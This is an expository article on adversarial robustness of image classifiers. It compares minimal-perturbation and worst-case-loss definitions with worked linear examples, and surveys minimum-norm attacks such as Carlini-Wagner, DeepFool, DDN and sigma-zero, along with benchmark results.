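# Smallest perturbation or worst-case loss: two definitions of adversarial robustness, and why training uses the second

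## Two ways to define robustness, and how they are related

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep producing correct outputs when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pig" or "airliner" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Modern interest in the subject began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly, changed the pixels by amounts a person can hardly see, and got wrong answers for every picture they tried. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Such inputs matter in practice wherever someone profits from a wrong answer. For example, the writer of a malicious program benefits when a slightly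 modified version gets past a detector.

Researchers use two definitions of robustness to compare classifiers. The first is the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier err. The second sets a maximum size and measures how badly the classifier does under the worst change within that limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives both as common choices. The two definitions are closely related, but the second has two versions that are easy to confuse, because "how badly" can mean the error rate or the average loss.

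### Basic terms

A classifier f takes an input x and returns a class. For a grey-scale image, x is a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The logits depend on the network's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

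Training uses a loss to measure how wrong the network is on an input x whose correct class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. The gradient with respect to x, with θ held fixed, shows which changes to the input raise the loss fastest. Many attacks use this gradient, including projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps to increase the loss and returns the input to the permitted region after each one.

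To compute these gradients directly, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes this access and calls the assumption realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that instead. Carlini and colleagues add the principle from cryptography that a defence should not rely on its design staying secret. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against attackers who know less, but the converse does not hold.

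The change that the attacker adds to x is the perturbation δ, so the perturbed input is x + δ. Three measures of its size are common. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on it lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. The ℓ0 measure counts the changed coordinates, regardless of how much each one changed. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 2. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. They are useful because a sufficiently small change under any of them should not change an image's true class. The set of perturbations the attacker may use is called the perturbation set. The most common choice is a ball of radius ε, which contains all perturbations of size at most ε.

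### Three quantities on one linear classifier

Let a classifier with two inputs have the score w·x + b, where w = (3, 4) and b = 0. It returns the positive class when the score is above zero and the negative class when it is below. A score of exactly zero counts as an error. The input x = (1, 0.5) belongs to the positive class. Its score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

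The minimal distance d(x, y) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err on x:

d(x, y) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }

Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem for a chosen wrong class, with pixel values confined to their legal range, and approximated the answer by numerical search. The smallest result over all wrong classes is d. The linear example needs no search. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Among all perturbations of Euclidean length ε, the one that points opposite to w lowers the score most, by ε‖w‖₂ = 5ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 1, so the ℓ2 distance is 1, and the nearest error is the point (0.4, −0.3).

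Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker moves both coordinates by ε, each against the sign of its weight. The score falls by (3 + 4)ε = 7ε, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, derive the same shift for any linear model and note that it can become large when the input has many coordinates, because many tiny changes add up. The ℓ0 distance is 1, since the attacker needs to change only the first coordinate, from 1 to −2/3. For any norm, the distance of a correctly classified input is the absolute value of its score divided by the *dual norm* of w, which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can move the score. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2, and the dual of ℓ∞ is the sum of absolute values.

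Robust error at ε is the share of inputs for which some perturbation of size at most ε causes an error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Each input contributes either 0 or 1 to robust error. Under the ℓ2 norm, the input (1, 0.5) contributes 0 when ε is below 1 and 1 when ε is at least 1.

The third quantity replaces the count of errors with a loss. The worst-case loss on an input is the largest loss L that any perturbation in the set can produce, and its expected value over the data is

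E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made minimising this expectation over θ the goal of training. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)). This loss rises as the score of a positive input falls, so the worst perturbation again points directly opposite to w. The lowest score within ℓ2 radius ε is 5 − 5ε, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(5ε − 5)). *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the worst perturbation of logistic regression for an arbitrary norm, and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to perturbations of the values entering a neural network's linear last layer.

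| ℓ2 radius ε | Lowest score, w = (3, 4) | Error within the radius? | Worst-case loss, w = (3, 4) | Worst-case loss, w = (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | no | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | yes (tie) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | yes | 2.58 | 5.01 |

The last column shows that when w doubles, every score doubles too, but the zero-score line stays in place, so the classifier gives the same answer on every input. The ℓ2 distance is now 10/10, which is still 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this invariance to look for the linear classifier with the largest distance to its training points. Since scaling w and b together changes neither the answers nor the distances, one can fix the size of w at 1. The loss does change when w doubles. It falls for perturbation radii below 1 and rises for radii above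 1, although the same perturbations succeed.

Of the three quantities, only the expected worst-case loss is a smooth target for training. Robust error is a count of mistakes, and a tiny change in θ usually alters no answers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) looks for differentiable upper bounds on its error terms for this reason. For a linear classifier, the minimal distance varies smoothly with w as long as the input is on the correct side of the boundary, but on the wrong side it stays at zero however far the input is from the boundary. In a neural network, it can also jump when a slight change in θ creates a new region of errors close to x. The worst-case loss changes continuously with θ in all these cases, and it still has a gradient for an input that the network gets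 badly wrong.

The expected worst-case loss gives an upper bound on robust error, although a loss such as 2.58 is not itself an error rate. If some permitted perturbation causes an error, the correct class has a probability of at most one half at that point, and the loss there is at least log 2, or 0.693. Robust error at ε is therefore at most the expected worst-case loss divided by 0.693. This supports the remark by Mądry and colleagues that a model whose worst-case loss nearly vanishes withstands every attack in the perturbation set. A large expected loss does not imply a large robust error, because a few inputs with enormous losses can raise the average while nearly all the others are safe.

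### From distances to error rates and back

The minimal distance and the robust error fit together without any slack. An input counts towards the robust error at ε if the nearest error lies within ε, so

robust error at ε = P( d(x, y) ≤ ε )

The identity requires d = 0 for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, which is natural because an attacker doesn't need to change them. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, the easiest attack requires a change of 0 in 20% of cases. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the identity in terms of robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls a point ε-robust when its distance is larger than ε.

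The two optimisation problems are linked in the same way. Take the logit margin, the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class, which is positive when the classifier errs. Its largest value within radius ε never decreases as ε grows, and d is the smallest radius at which it reaches zero. In the linear example this largest margin is 5ε − 5. An attacker can minimise the size of δ subject to a margin of at least zero, or maximise the margin subject to a size of at most ε. Both searches find points on the curve of largest margin against ε. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls the two problems the min-radius form and the max-loss form. *Adversarial Attack* (Chan, 2020) presents them as equivalent, together with a third form that uses the sum of the size and a weighted margin. However, Szegedy and colleagues,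 who used such a sum with the loss in place of the margin, state that it gives the exact minimal distance for convex losses but only an approximation for neural networks.

Three more inputs of the positive class illustrate the identity. With w = (3, 4), the input (0.2, 0.1) has score 1 and ℓ2 distance 0.2, and (2, 1) has score 10 and distance 2. The input (−1, 0) has score −3, so it is already misclassified and its distance is 0. Together with (1, 0.5), the four distances are 0, 0.2, 1 and 2. Robust error is 1/4 at ε = 0, where it equals the ordinary error rate, and rises to 1/2 at ε = 0.2, 3/4 at ε = 1 and 1 at ε = 2. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* splits robust error into natural error, from inputs misclassified without any perturbation (d = 0), and boundary error, from correctly classified inputs too close to the boundary (0 < d ≤ ε). At ε = 0.5 each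 part is 1/4. The average worst-case loss at that radius is about 1.82, and roughly three quarters of it comes from the misclassified input (−1, 0).

The robust error at one radius is thus one point on the cumulative distribution of d. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting robust error as a function of ε. The distances determine the robust error at every radius, but they can't be recovered from the robust error at a single radius.

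The conditions "some perturbation of size at most ε causes an error" and "d ≤ ε" can disagree when d is exactly ε. Suppose that a score of exactly zero counted as correct. Then no perturbation of length 1 or less would cause an error on (1, 0.5), but errors would exist at every length above 1, so d, the lower limit of these lengths, would still be 1. With ε = 1, the second condition would hold and the first would not. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, treat the two versions as separate definitions. The first enlarges the region of errors by all points from which a perturbation of size at most ε reaches it, and the second by all points at distance at most ε. Pydi and Jog show that the first can fail to be well defined for irregular regions, and that the second can count errors the attacker could reach only by slightly exceeding the budget. In practice, the versions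 differ only if a noticeable share of inputs lies at distance exactly ε.

The second identity concerns the mean. Any distance d is the length of the interval of radii from 0 to d, which are the radii at which the input is still safe. Averaging over inputs gives

E[ d(x, y) ] = ∫ (robust accuracy at ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ∞

For the four inputs, the mean distance is (0 + 0.2 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.8. Robust accuracy is 3/4 up to radius 0.2, then 1/2 up to radius 1, then 1/4 up to radius 2, so the area under this curve is also 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.8. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the discrete counterpart for strings of bits, where the distance is the number of flipped bits and a sum over whole numbers replaces the integral. The area under the curve that Scionis and colleagues use to compare attacks is the same integral, cut off at the radius where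 their strongest combination of attacks has broken every input.

Classifiers with the same mean distance can have different robust errors at a given ε. If all four distances were 0.8, the mean would be the same as in the example, but the robust error at ε = 0.5 would be 0 instead of 1/2. A classifier that returns "positive" for every input has an infinite distance on all positive inputs, and hence an infinite mean, even though it is wrong on every negative one. Carlini and colleagues mention the median as an alternative that is less sensitive to such cases. A large mean distance also does not imply high accuracy. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues estimated an average minimal distortion of 0.14 per pixel for a heavily regularised linear classifier with 20% test error, and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers and 1.64% test error.

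For large networks these distances are estimates. A successful attack shows only that d is no larger than the perturbation it found, so distances estimated from attacks can be too large but not too small. By both identities, any resulting error in robust accuracy or mean distance is also an overestimate. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives the same caution about robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may still be found.

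*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) made an early proposal to measure how often a network fails separately from how small a perturbation makes it fail. It defines two statistics using the ℓ∞ distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example and a threshold ε, set to 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. *Adversarial frequency* is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε. *Adversarial severity* is the mean distance among those inputs, so a smaller number is worse. The two statistics can rank networks differently, because a network that fails rarely may still fail at smaller distances than one that fails often. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

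### What counts as an error

For the four inputs, with the ℓ2 norm and ε = 1, the statistics of Bastani and colleagues give a frequency of 3/4 and a severity of 0.6. The distances listed above would give a severity of (0 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.4. The results differ because the list assigns the misclassified input (−1, 0) a distance of 0, while Bastani and colleagues use its distance to a different prediction, which is 3/5, whether or not the current prediction is right.

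Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "error" for a perturbed input. Under *prediction change*, the attacker succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original input. Under *corrupted instance*, the answer must differ from the true label of the original input. Both d(x, y) and the training objective of Mądry and colleagues use this meaning. Under *error region*, the answer must differ from the true label of the perturbed input. The three meanings agree if the classifier was right on the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Both conditions are plausible for imperceptible changes to photographs, and many papers don't specify which meaning they use.

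These definitions give different results when a small perturbation can change the true class. In the error-region sense, a perfect classifier has zero risk and infinite distance because it is never wrong. In the other two senses, it can look fragile because it correctly changes its answer when the true class changes. Pydi and Jog state that, with two classes, the corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that a perturbation that changes the true label should not count as adversarial, and attributes some claims that robustness and accuracy conflict to the looser definition.

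Diochnos and colleagues also found a case in which the usual definitions overstate a classifier's robustness. Inputs were random strings of 100 bits, and the true label was positive if all the bits in some hidden subset were 1. The learning algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a bit from the rule whenever a positive example contradicts it. With 20 or more bits in the hidden subset, positive examples are so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never included one, and the algorithm kept its initial rule. To change that rule's answer from negative to positive, an attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. To make the rule wrong, an attacker only has to turn the zeros within the hidden subset into ones, about 10 flips when the subset has 20 bits, because the true label is then positive while the rule still returns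 negative. The first two definitions therefore give an average distance of about 50, while the error-region definition gives about 10.

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default. It is hard to use in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. Experiments on images therefore compare the classifier's answer with the original label and assume the perturbation radius is too small to change the true class.

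## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the minimal distance d(x, y). For a neural network, researchers estimate it with a minimum-norm attack, a numerical search for the smallest perturbation that makes the network err. The main obstacle is that the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y has no gradient for the search to follow, because the predicted class is constant over regions of inputs and jumps at the decision boundary. Most of the attacks below replace the condition with something smoother, and they differ mainly in the replacement.

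### The L-BFGS attack

In the notation of Szegedy and colleagues, with r for the perturbation, l for the chosen wrong class and m for the number of pixel values, the minimal-distance problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they solved a substitute:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss measures how far the network is from classifying the image as l, so lowering it pushes the image towards that class. The constant c sets the weight on the perturbation's size. Szegedy and colleagues searched over c, minimising the sum for each value with box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable between given limits.

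They write that they looked for the minimum c for which the result reaches class l. Taken literally, this would give poor answers, because c multiplies the size term. A tiny c gives size almost no weight, so the search runs far past the boundary to lower the loss a little more. A very large c penalizes size so heavily that r stays at zero. The search should look for the largest c for which the result still reaches class l.

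The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and the input (1, 0.5) shows this, ignoring the pixel limits. The score is 5, and a perturbation of length t opposite to w lowers it to 5 − 5t. With the logistic loss towards the negative class, the substitute problem is to minimise ct + log(1 + exp(5 − 5t)). The solution is t = 1.78 for c = 0.1 and t = 1.28 for c = 1. At c = 2.5 it is 1, the true distance. At c = 4 it is 0.72, which is too short to cause an error. The "minimum c" wording fits the form Carlini and Wagner later used, in which the constant multiplies the loss term. Dividing the sum by c turns one form into the other, so the largest c becomes the smallest weight 1/c on the loss.

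### Distortion and transfer

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested six classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and recorded the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images to 0%. These averages ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. Each image has 784 pixels, so this range corresponds to ℓ2 distances of about 1.6 to 3.9.

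For AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs, the average perturbation over 64 images was 0.0065 per value, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In the paper's printed examples, AlexNet labelled every perturbed photograph an ostrich. The figure is small partly because AlexNet takes about 150,000 values per photograph. Over that many values, 0.0065 per value is an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5, which is within the range for the digits.

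They also tested each classifier on images perturbed for the others. A network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images perturbed for a network with two layers of 200 units, at an average distortion of 0.065. The 100-unit network made no errors on the original training images, and only 5% when they were altered with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of the images perturbed for the 100-unit network. Some of the higher error rates in the experiment mean little, because the classifier being tested was already inaccurate. For instance, the heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the images perturbed for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unperturbed training images.

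In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the training images in half and trained networks on each half. A network trained on the second half misclassified 2.1% of the unperturbed test images and 5.9% of those perturbed to fool a network of the same shape trained on the first half. When they enlarged these perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of the same size. A minimal perturbation moves an image barely across one network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. The smallest perturbation therefore measures the robustness of the network it was computed for, but it is a weak attack on other networks.

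### Treating the boundary as flat

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) removed the constant c. It starts from the linear case, where the nearest error is the orthogonal projection of the input onto the boundary. For a score w·x + b, the projection moves x by −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖₂². In the example, this is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), so the nearest error is at (0.4, −0.3).

For a neural network, DeepFool replaces each class score with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step that would reach the nearest boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats until the network's answer changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the update. For every wrong class, the attack estimates the distance to the boundary with that class by dividing the gap between its score and the right class's score by the ℓ2 norm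 of the difference between their gradients. A class 2 points behind with a gradient difference of norm 4 is an estimated 0.5 away, while a class 1 point behind with a norm of 1 is an estimated 1 away, so DeepFool steps towards the boundary with the first class.

This search takes only a few steps, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. The early steps follow approximations that may be wrong by the time the search reaches the boundary, and the search stops at the first misclassified input without checking for a closer one.

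The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) uses the same linear approximation and addresses both weaknesses. At each step, it projects both the current point and the original input onto the approximate boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the projections. The pull towards the original input keeps the perturbation from drifting. After finding a misclassified point, FAB moves part of the way back towards the original input and continues searching, keeping the closest misclassified point it has found.

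### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the weighted sum and asked which penalty should stand in for the misclassification condition. They required a function that is zero or negative exactly when the network answers the target class t, and they compared seven candidates on MNIST. Their final ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, 0 )

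The second term is a logit margin for a chosen target. It is positive until the target has the highest logit and zero from then on. On the linear example, the sum is t² + c · max(5 − 5t, 0), where t now stands for the length of the perturbation. Its minimum is at exactly t = 1 for every c of at least 0.4, because going further no longer reduces the penalty once the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy in the earlier example gave the right distance at only one value of c.

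The choice of c matters more for neural networks, because a large c makes the first gradient steps move towards the target class regardless of the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In their tests, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. For randomly chosen target classes, the margin penalty gave a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.47 and cross-entropy gave 4.35. A penalty on the target's probability instead of its logit succeeded only 55% of the time, with an average c of about a million. The softmax makes the probability nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large later on.

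To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack optimises an unbounded vector w and sets each pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2. This avoids clipping pixels after each step, which is useful because clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Stored images allow only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so rounding can remove the effect of very small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if it no longer works as well, adjust single pixels until it does.

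The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms needed their own versions of the attack. The ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent tends to shrink one pixel's change while another grows. The ℓ∞ attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all changes are below it. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification.

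This search takes a lot of computation. The comparison of penalties used 20 values of c for each image and 10,000 gradient steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per target class. The resulting images were much closer to the originals than those from earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the mean ℓ2 distance to the nearest wrong class was 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, so relying on DeepFool would have overestimated the network's mean distance by a factor of five. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the distances were 0.32 and 0.91.

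The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender first trains a network whose logits are divided by a temperature T, often 100, before the softmax. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. At test time, the defender sets T to 1. The second network learned to produce logits large enough to offset the division, so without it they are about 100 times too large. Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The softmax then gives nearly all probability to one class, and the gradient of the loss becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

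Older attacks that followed this gradient made no progress. But distillation had hardly moved the boundary, just as doubling w in the linear example changed the loss but none of the distances. An attack on the logits still has a gradient, and Carlini and Wagner's succeeded on every image under all three norms. For random targets, distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, far less than the older attacks' 0.5% success rate suggested. The old L-BFGS attack also worked again once it used the margin penalty, so it had failed because of its loss, not because it searched for a minimal perturbation.

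### Changing the radius during the search

Most of the computation in Carlini and Wagner's attack comes from starting again for each value of c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, an attack that doesn't need c and adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately. At each step, DDN uses the gradient of the loss to improve the direction, ignoring the gradient's size, and then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. The radius shrinks by a fixed percentage if the perturbed input causes an error and grows otherwise.

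In the linear example, the distance is 1 and the gradient gives the right direction at once. A search that starts at radius 1.2 and changes it by 5% at each step next tries 1.14, 1.083, 1.029 and 0.977. The last radius is too small, so the next is 1.026, and the search keeps crossing the boundary in both directions. DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. It uses the misclassification condition only as a yes-or-no test that sets the next radius. DDN reached distances comparable to the best attacks of its time in far fewer steps, and its developers' entry came first among untargeted attacks in the 2018 NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge.

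The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Until it finds a first misclassified input, it sets the radius with a linear estimate like DeepFool's, which is the gap between the scores divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. After that, it shrinks or enlarges the radius by a percentage that falls over the run, so the search crosses the boundary in smaller steps and settles near it.

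The ℓ0 measure remains difficult for these methods because a count of changed pixel values has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack divides the sum by the number of input values, adds a loss that is zero if the input is misclassified and at least 1 if not, and minimises the total. The divided sum can't exceed 1, so a perturbation that fails never has a lower total than one that succeeds, and the attack again needs no constant c. Gradient descent on this objective leaves many tiny changes, so after every step σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold to zero. It then raises the threshold if the input is misclassified and lowers it if not.

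On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero needed to change a median of 11 of the 3,072 input values, against 26 for FMN. The strongest alternative, the Brendel-Bethge attack, needed 16. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. On one ImageNet network the two attacks found medians of 13 and 14, but σ-zero took 2.8 seconds per image and Brendel-Bethge took 205. Without a misclassified image to start from, the Brendel-Bethge attack found an error for only 14.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, so Cinà, Villani and colleagues recorded its median distance as infinite, the same value a perfectly robust network would get.

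### Attacks that see only labels

Decision-based attacks use only the class that the network returns. The Boundary Attack of 2018 is the best-known early example. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. It then proposes a small random move that keeps the distance to the original image about the same, followed by a small step towards the original, and accepts the move only if the network still misclassifies the result. Over many moves, the image travels along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original.

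Defenses that flatten or scramble gradients don't stop attacks that use only the model's predicted labels, because these attacks check directly whether the image is misclassified. The smallest-perturbation formulation suits them well, since an attacker who sees only labels cannot measure a loss but can always measure the distance to the original image. However, these attacks usually need many thousands of queries per image, because a single label gives far less information than a gradient over thousands of pixels.

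### Cost and ranking

For gradient-based attacks, the fairest unit of cost is the number of passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits and a backward pass computes a gradient. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 passes per image. Their score compares the distances from one attack with the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each input:

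score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy without perturbation, A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against radius, A* is the same area for the smallest distances found, and ε₀ is the radius at which the curve for A* reaches zero. The area equals the mean distance, so an attack scores higher when the mean distance it finds is smaller. For the four inputs with distances 0, 0.2, 1 and 2, ρ is 0.75, ε₀ is 2 and A* is 0.8. An attack that found 0.4 instead of 0.2 and was otherwise perfect would have an area of 0.85 and a score of 93%. An attack can therefore score high despite a large relative error on the most fragile inputs.

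The table gives ℓ2 scores, in per cent, on three CIFAR-10 networks. The third network uses a defence that makes its gradients misleading. The pass counts are averages on the undefended network. APGD is a form of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically and works at a fixed radius.

| Attack | Forward / backward passes | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Misleading gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
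| DDN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| APGD with radius search | 958 / 938 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| FMN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| FAB | 361 / 1,620 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 999 / 999 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 4 / 24 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |

DeepFool uses about one seventieth of the passes but finds clearly larger perturbations. FAB and DeepFool fail on the third network, where a linear approximation is a poor guide to where the boundary lies. They still caused errors on 98% and 92% of the images there, respectively, but with perturbations far larger than necessary, so reporting the success rate without the distance would have hidden the failure. Carlini and Wagner's attack does nearly as well as the newer ones, even though the cap limited it to about 1,000 gradient steps instead of 200,000. Its ranking applies only to this budget.

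Averaged over all five CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark, σ-zero leads for ℓ0 with 98.4%, ahead of FMN with 85.3%. PDPGD, which adjusts the weight between size and misclassification during the run, leads for ℓ1 with 93.2%. DDN and APGD share first place for ℓ2 with 92.9%, and a version of APGD that tries several target classes leads for ℓ∞ with 97.6%. APGD was not designed to find minimal perturbations, so Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran it at ten radii per image, doubling the radius after a failure and halving it after a success until they had bracketed the distance, and then narrowing the bracket. Its strong results show that a good solver for one of the two optimisation problems can, in practice, serve the other.

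Implementation matters almost as much as the choice of method. For ℓ1, one library's version of APGD scored 26%, while the original scored 90.9%. The library's version restarted the search five times and used up its passes before it reached small radii. Nearly all the leading attacks use only the direction of the gradient, not its size, and the top-ranked ones all vary their step size.

Because no single attack is best on every input, Scionis and colleagues ran several on each image and kept the smallest perturbation found. They built their combinations in steps, each time giving more passes to the attack that improved the result most per pass. They also added a version of APGD that changes its radius during the run, following FMN's rule. In the combinations with 12,000 passes, σ-zero received most of the passes for ℓ0, and the new APGD version received 75% for ℓ1 and 62.5% for ℓ∞. For ℓ2,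 the passes went to the new APGD version and two methods that, like PDPGD, adjust the weight of the misclassification term as they run. DDN received none, although it ties for best on ℓ2 when attacks run alone. A combination gains only from attacks that succeed where its other members do badly. On 13 networks not used in the tuning, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard test at a single radius, on all 13 for ℓ2 but on only 5 for ℓ∞.

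Every distance in these comparisons is only an upper bound on d(x, y), including the reference distances used for scoring, which are the smallest that a particular set of attacks has found. Two attacks may find the same distance and both miss a closer error. Scionis and colleagues combine only gradient-based attacks, which can all miss the same errors on a network whose gradients are a poor guide to where errors lie. Proving that no smaller perturbation exists requires an exact solver or a certificate.

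## Attacks that maximise the loss within a fixed radius

A minimum-norm attack has to satisfy the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y, which gives the search no direction. Fixing the radius swaps the two parts of the problem. The size of the perturbation becomes the constraint, and the classifier moves into the objective:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss has a gradient, and the size limit needs no weighting constant c. If a step takes δ outside the ball, projection moves it to the nearest point in the ball, which takes very little computation. For the ℓ∞ ball, projection clips every coordinate of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. For the ℓ2 ball, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε. The maximisation is still difficult because a neural network's loss can have many local maxima in the ball.

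### From worst-case statistics to neural networks

Judging a decision by its worst outcome is a much older idea than adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trace their training objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work of 1939 and 1945 led to decision rules that minimise the maximum risk, the largest expected loss under any state of the world considered possible. Robust optimisation applies the same principle to problems with uncertain data. The modeller specifies an uncertainty set of all the values the data might take, then looks for the solution with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. In adversarial robustness, each input has its own uncertainty set, so the attacker picks a separate worst case for each input, and the resulting losses are then averaged over the data.

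For some models, the worst-case loss has a formula. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) gives the example of least-squares regression, which chooses coefficients v to make the vector Av − b as short as possible. If an adversary may add any matrix of size at most γ to the data A, the greatest length this vector can have is ‖Av − b‖₂ + γ‖v‖₂. The robust problem is therefore an ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Logistic regression has a formula too, but neural networks generally don't, so estimating their worst-case loss requires a search for each input.

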